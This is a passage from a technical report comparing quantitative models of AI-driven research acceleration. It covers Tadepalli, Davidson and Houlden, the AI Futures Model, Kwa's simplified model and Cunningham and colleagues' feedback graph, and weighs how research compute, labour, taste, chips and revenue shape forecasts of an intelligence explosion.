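In the second formula, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. He uses the growth of METR's time horizons to infer how fast the human share shrinks, counting only the 46 percent of that growth he attributes to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do.

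The efficiency figure should describe how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Falling prices of open models on a science test suggest a rate of 1.17, but the data cover few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combines this estimate with three estimates based on training.

In 49 percent of his random draws, both returns exceed 1, though he says this figure should not be read as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

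Tadepalli deliberately leaves out research compute and describes his paper as a theory of what AI labour could contribute. This affects his numbers because the 0.86 is the growth rate of staff alone, so he attributes to labour any progress that came from running more experiments. If compute supplied two thirds of research effort and grew at OpenAI's rate of 1.3 a year, total effort grew at about 1.15, and the efficiency return falls to 0.80. During an explosion with fixed compute, only the third that comes from labour would keep growing, and the return would be 0.27. With Greenblatt's later exponent of 0.45 for compute, the fixed-compute return would be 0.48.

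The figure of 1.07 needs no correction only if near-frontier experiments are the only useful ones and their number has stayed constant. Growth in experiments would then explain none of the past progress, so a takeoff with the same number of experiments would be at no disadvantage. A correction would still be needed if labour ran into diminishing returns as it outgrew the experiments. If half of research effort depended on a fixed number of experiments, and σ between experiments and labour were also 0.61, effort could never triple, however much labour grew.

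Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck compares efficiency only with capability. A shortage of compute for experiments could limit progress before either does. His calculation that cutting the efficiency return by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion also leaves out experiments. If the model included them, the return might already be well below 1.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

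Suppose extra AI copies raise a company's research labour 100-fold overnight while its compute for experiments stays the same. The table shows the initial effect in the two most recent models. Tadepalli doesn't estimate λ separately, so both calculations use Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6.

| Model | Research effort | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 10× | 4× |
| Tadepalli, AI can do at least 99% of tasks | 100× | 16× |
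| Tadepalli, AI can do 90% of tasks | 68× | 13× |
| Tadepalli, AI can do 50% of tasks | 5.5× | 2.8× |

The gap between 4 and 16 comes entirely from whether research compute is a separate input. With ε set to 0, Davidson and Houlden's equation would also give 16. Tadepalli's model can give the more pessimistic result, but only when people still have to do a large part of the work.

The difference grows as the feedback loop runs. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, starting from a doubling time of three months and ignoring limits to software, the next ten doublings of A take about six and a half months. With ε at 0 and the other values unchanged, they take 24 days. This comparison overstates the gap, because someone who thought compute didn't matter would credit past progress to labour alone and arrive at a different r. With Tadepalli's value of 1.07 for r, the ten doublings take about seven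 weeks.

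## Takeoff models in which compute keeps growing

A company with fast-improving AI would want more chips and could probably raise the money for them. Some models therefore let compute grow during a takeoff, either on a schedule the forecasters choose or in response to AI progress. The four questions about experiments also apply to these models.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In 2023, the funder Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, an early formal model of takeoff. Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost everything. He then split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute would take AI from doing 20 percent of them to doing them all. If that gap were 10,000-fold, for example, and effective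 compute grew tenfold a year, AI would cross it in four years. At a hundredfold a year, it would take two.

The AI Futures Project describes the research side of the framework in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The inputs to research are the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for running AI researchers (K), and the compute for experiments (E). The research equation relates these inputs to improvements in algorithms. Effective compute (A·T) determines which tasks AI can do next. Davidson's model also includes hardware research, so AI leads to better chips.

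With Davidson's original settings, the framework predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and updated settings give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson does not claim that the framework is a good model of progress after AI has automated all AI research.

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, includes a similar calculation in a model of the whole economy. Economic output pays for chips, AI systems running on those chips automate more work, and this automation raises output. Expanding chip production quickly costs extra, which slows the loop. GATE mainly divides compute between training and inference, so it is less useful for studying experiments. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034.

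### How the AI Futures Model combines coding, taste and chips

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues replaced their AI 2027 forecasts with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model divides research labour into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace all of a company's coders using 5 percent of the company's compute. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which also makes human researchers obsolete.

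The model first works out how much coding labour, L, people and AI supply together. It then combines this labour with research compute to get the company's experiment throughput:

throughput = (γ·E^(0.65ρ) + (1 − γ)·L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 allow for diminishing returns, so 100 times the coding labour counts as only 10 times as much. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements. The table shows the factor by which throughput rises, with γ set at 0.5 for illustration.

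| Coding labour | Same research compute | 10 times the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 1 million times | 13 | 38 |
| Unlimited | 88 | 391 |

Increasing compute tenfold doubles throughput at first, but raises it 4.5-fold once coding labour is unlimited, so compute becomes the constraint after AI has automated coding. The maximum speed-up from unlimited coding labour is a guess, and the developers' 90 percent interval for it runs from 2 to about 200 times.

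Research taste has no such ceiling at this stage, because the model multiplies throughput by it:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·taste·throughput

A company whose research taste doubles gets twice as much from the same experiments, no matter how few chips it has. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it surpasses.

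Suppose taste rises by m percent for each 1 percent rise in effective compute. If coding labour and compute stay fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+m−1), so progress accelerates only if m is above 1 − φ, which the developers call a taste-only singularity. With their median values, m is 0.248 and 1 − φ is 0.315, so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. Progress slows in this median case, but m is high enough for a taste-only singularity in 38 percent of the simulations.

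More chips can make up the difference. Suppose coding labour is abundant and taste is far from its limits. The growth rate of A then changes, in proportional terms, by

m·(g_A + g_T) + 0.65·g_E − (1 − φ)·g_A

With fixed chips and the median values, this is −0.067·g_A, so growth always slows. If training and research compute both grow 65 percent a year (0.5 in natural-log units), this becomes 0.45 − 0.067·g_A, and progress keeps accelerating until A is growing about 800-fold a year. So a company that fell just short of an explosion on fixed chips could have an extremely fast takeoff with ordinary growth in compute.

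The model's compute grows on a schedule that doesn't respond to AI progress. The model leaves out automated chip design, automated chip production and the growth of the wider economy. Its developers think these omissions make it underestimate the chance of a takeoff in less than ten years.

The company in the model also splits its compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed percentages. One of the developers explains that they didn't look for the best split because, to maximize its effective compute at the end of the year, the company would have to use everything for experiments first and then switch entirely to training on a particular date. No real company works like that, since it has to release models along the way.

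### What changed from AI 2027

AI 2027's model counted only labour as an input to software progress. With Lifland's median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder (a milestone similar to the automated coder but more demanding) in January 2027. The new model moved that date to December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
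| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and similar inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research compute counted as an input | 1 year |

The first row mostly reflects corrections of mistakes. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help.

The takeoff after that also became slower. In AI 2027's model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Only 17 percent of the new simulations accelerate that strongly when only taste improves. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation takes five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence.

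Lifland's own median was two years. He gave a 60 percent chance that this stage would take less than three years, compared with 43 percent in the model, partly because the model leaves out hardware automation. He also thought that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments, which the model doesn't allow. Davidson makes essentially the same argument against a low ceiling on research labour.

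### Kwa's eight-parameter version

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what drives the results. Thomas Kwa built a version with eight, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In this report's notation, his research equation is

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·[(L/(1 − f))^(1−ε)·E^ε]^λ

Here L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do 90 percent of tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as many people. f rises with effective compute but never quite reaches 1. Kwa uses the same figures for research compute and training compute, so his model can't represent a company moving chips from one to the other.

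He puts labour's exponent, 1 − ε, between 0.12 and 0.35, which gives compute most of the weight. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold a year from 2030, and growth slows gradually after that. In the median simulation, 99 percent of AI research is automated in 2032. By 2035, research output has risen 300- to 3,000-fold in most simulations.

Nearly all of that increase comes from chips. With each parameter at the middle of its range, compute grows about 1,000-fold between 2026 and 2035, which multiplies research output by more than 100. Hiring and the automation of 99 percent of tasks together multiply it by only about 4.

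The feedback loop is correspondingly weak. Once AI can do most tasks, a 1 percent rise in A shrinks the remaining human share by 0.24 to 0.67 percent. Even at the most favourable end of every range, the strength of the loop is

r × (1 − ε) × 0.67 = 3.3 × 0.35 × 0.67 ≈ 0.78

Under the assumptions of Kwa's model, progress would always slow down if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Kwa made several of these assumptions deliberately conservative. For example, he leaves out superhuman research taste. He therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of the takeoff afterwards.

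In the other direction, he uses the Cobb-Douglas form instead of treating labour and compute as slight complements. He argues that this makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he studies. In simulations that reach 99 percent automation around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today. In simulations that reach it around 2035, compute has grown about as fast as the number of coders.

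### Three revisions in a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts three times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster progress in coding agents.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) based its forecast mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. This simple version of the forecast puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

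The August version also simulates the training run that a company needs before new algorithms can improve its AI researchers. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. It also lets the developers estimate how policies that reduce the compute for AI development would affect progress. But they hadn't updated their compute projections since December, and according to the August update, Halstead had come to expect more spending on chips.

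The November revision was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

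One of their methods keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the simulations that remain. Simpler methods, most of which extrapolate recent trends, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

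The filtered forecast relies heavily on the figure of 1.7, since the simulations that pass the filter were very unlikely under the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the figure does not sufficiently account for research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, twice as much research compute as the trend implies would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI labour. If extra compute explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, the forecasters kept the wrong simulations.

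Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. He calculates that if research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, even a sevenfold speed-up would be equivalent to having 49 times the staff. The company should then prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its AI. By the same formula, it should also prefer losing 91 percent of its research compute.

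When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these answers leave out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is so wide that one of the two surveys is probably a poor measure of how much AI helps.

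### The feedback graph

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues make it easier to see how such estimates affect a takeoff by drawing AI development as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up.

In the core loop, better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which finds further improvements to algorithms. This last step also uses research compute. If compute strongly complements AI capability, a shortage of compute limits how much more capable AI can improve algorithms, which weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave open the formula for how people, AI and experiments combine, and argue that a company could measure the elasticity directly without understanding that formula.

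AI may also help with only some algorithms. Suppose a training pipeline has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part's compute use, the pipeline would still need half its original compute, so efficiency could at most double. Progress would speed up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Those may often be areas where experiments take little compute.

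Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per natural-log unit of effective compute) > 1

Epoch AI's data show a gain of about 6.5 ECI points for each natural-log unit of compute. If r is 1, an extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, which gives the 15 percent threshold.

The 9 percent estimate comes from spreading the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 (ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). At that rate, the loop has a strength of 0.56, a little over half the strength required.

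The fourfold figure describes people's work, but research also needs experiments. If labour supplies 55 percent of research effort, as in Greenblatt's formula, the gain per point drops to about 5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an estimate that doesn't rely on surveys. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth as much to AI researchers as 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of R&D spending gives the gain in research effort.

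| Basis for the estimate | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| The same, with labour at 55% of effort | 4.8% | 0.31 |
| Uplift from 4 to 12 over 7.5 points | 14.6% | 0.95 |
| The same, with labour at 55% of effort | 8.1% | 0.52 |
| Inference at 8% of R&D spending | 1.2–2.4% | 0.08–0.16 |

The third and fourth rows use the later polls at Anthropic. They assume that capabilities rose for six months at 15 points a year, the pace in the August update. The last row uses the rough estimate of OpenAI's inference spending from earlier in this report. That share was growing very quickly, so this row may soon be out of date.

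Later evidence therefore brings the loop close to the threshold only if the Anthropic surveys are accurate and experiments hardly matter. If both surveys are far off and the true speed-up is closer to OpenAI's 1.3, the loop is still weak. For instance, a 1.3-fold speed-up over just five points would be about 5 percent per point, before accounting for experiments.

The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, with research effort still tripling, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7 percent, so the original 9 percent would be enough. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

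### From revenue to more chips

The calibration leaves out money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and the company can use these for training, for experiments or for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to the core loop. Leaving out data, and assuming that spending on chips rises in proportion to revenue, their condition becomes

r·x + u + r·s·u > 1

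Here x is the percentage by which research effort rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent, u is the same figure for revenue, and s is the share of research effort that comes from E and K together. The first term represents the core loop, the second represents revenue that pays for larger training runs, and the third represents revenue that pays for research compute.

If r is 1, x is 0.56 and s is two thirds, u needs to be only 0.26 for the loops together to reach the threshold. The August update from the AI Futures Project reports that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, u would then be about 1, and larger training runs alone would be enough to sustain the acceleration.

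That figure is almost certainly too high. Revenue has also grown because customers have learned to use AI and because AI companies have used a larger share of their chips to serve them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect revenue growth to slow. AI companies have paid for most of their chips with investors' money, so spending needn't follow revenue closely. And if everyone tries to buy more chips at once, the price of compute rises.

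The feedback loop through revenue is also slower than the loop through software. A better algorithm can help AI researchers after the next training run, while a large data centre takes years to build. Local opposition can add to the delay. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An acceleration driven by revenue could therefore be self-sustaining and still take years to become dramatic.

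*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of industries. Discoveries in one industry make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Two weak feedback loops can combine to produce an acceleration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent better software speeds up software progress by 0.7 percent and the growth of the chip stock by 0.4 percent, and that 1 percent more chips speeds up chip growth by 0.7 percent and software progress by 0.4 percent. Neither software nor chips can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both rise by 1 percent, each then improves 1.1 percent faster, so together they accelerate.

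In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth still becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The infinite growth shouldn't be taken literally, for the reasons Ord gives about generation times. Six years would be slow compared with the takeoffs in the fixed-compute models, some of which finish within a year, and it would leave time to build many more data centres and chip factories.

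### The models side by side

The table compares the main models on the four questions. It includes Eth and Davidson's Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which measures past research effort by the number of human researchers. The table omits GATE and the network model because they mainly concern the wider economy.

| Model | Is research compute a separate input? | Must experiments grow with the frontier? | Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper? | Can the stock of chips grow? |
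|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | No, only a correction to r | Partly, through the correction | Not modelled | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | Yes | No | No | Not in the main version |
| Tadepalli's efficiency model | No | Not modelled | Not modelled | No |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson's 2023 framework | Yes | No | No | Yes |
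| AI Futures Model | Yes | No | No | Yes, on a schedule |
| Kwa | Yes, but it grows in step with training compute | No | No | Yes, on a schedule |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Left open | Left open | Yes, through revenue |

None of the models with growing compute requires experiments to get larger as frontier training runs do. In the AI Futures Model, final training runs grow as fast as research compute because the company splits its chips in fixed percentages. If only near-frontier experiments were useful, the company could not run more of them each year as its compute grew. With ten times the chips, the ceiling on throughput would then stay at 88 instead of rising to 391. Kwa's forecast would lose most of its hundredfold gain from compute, but the estimated return to AI labour would also be higher, which would offset part of the loss.
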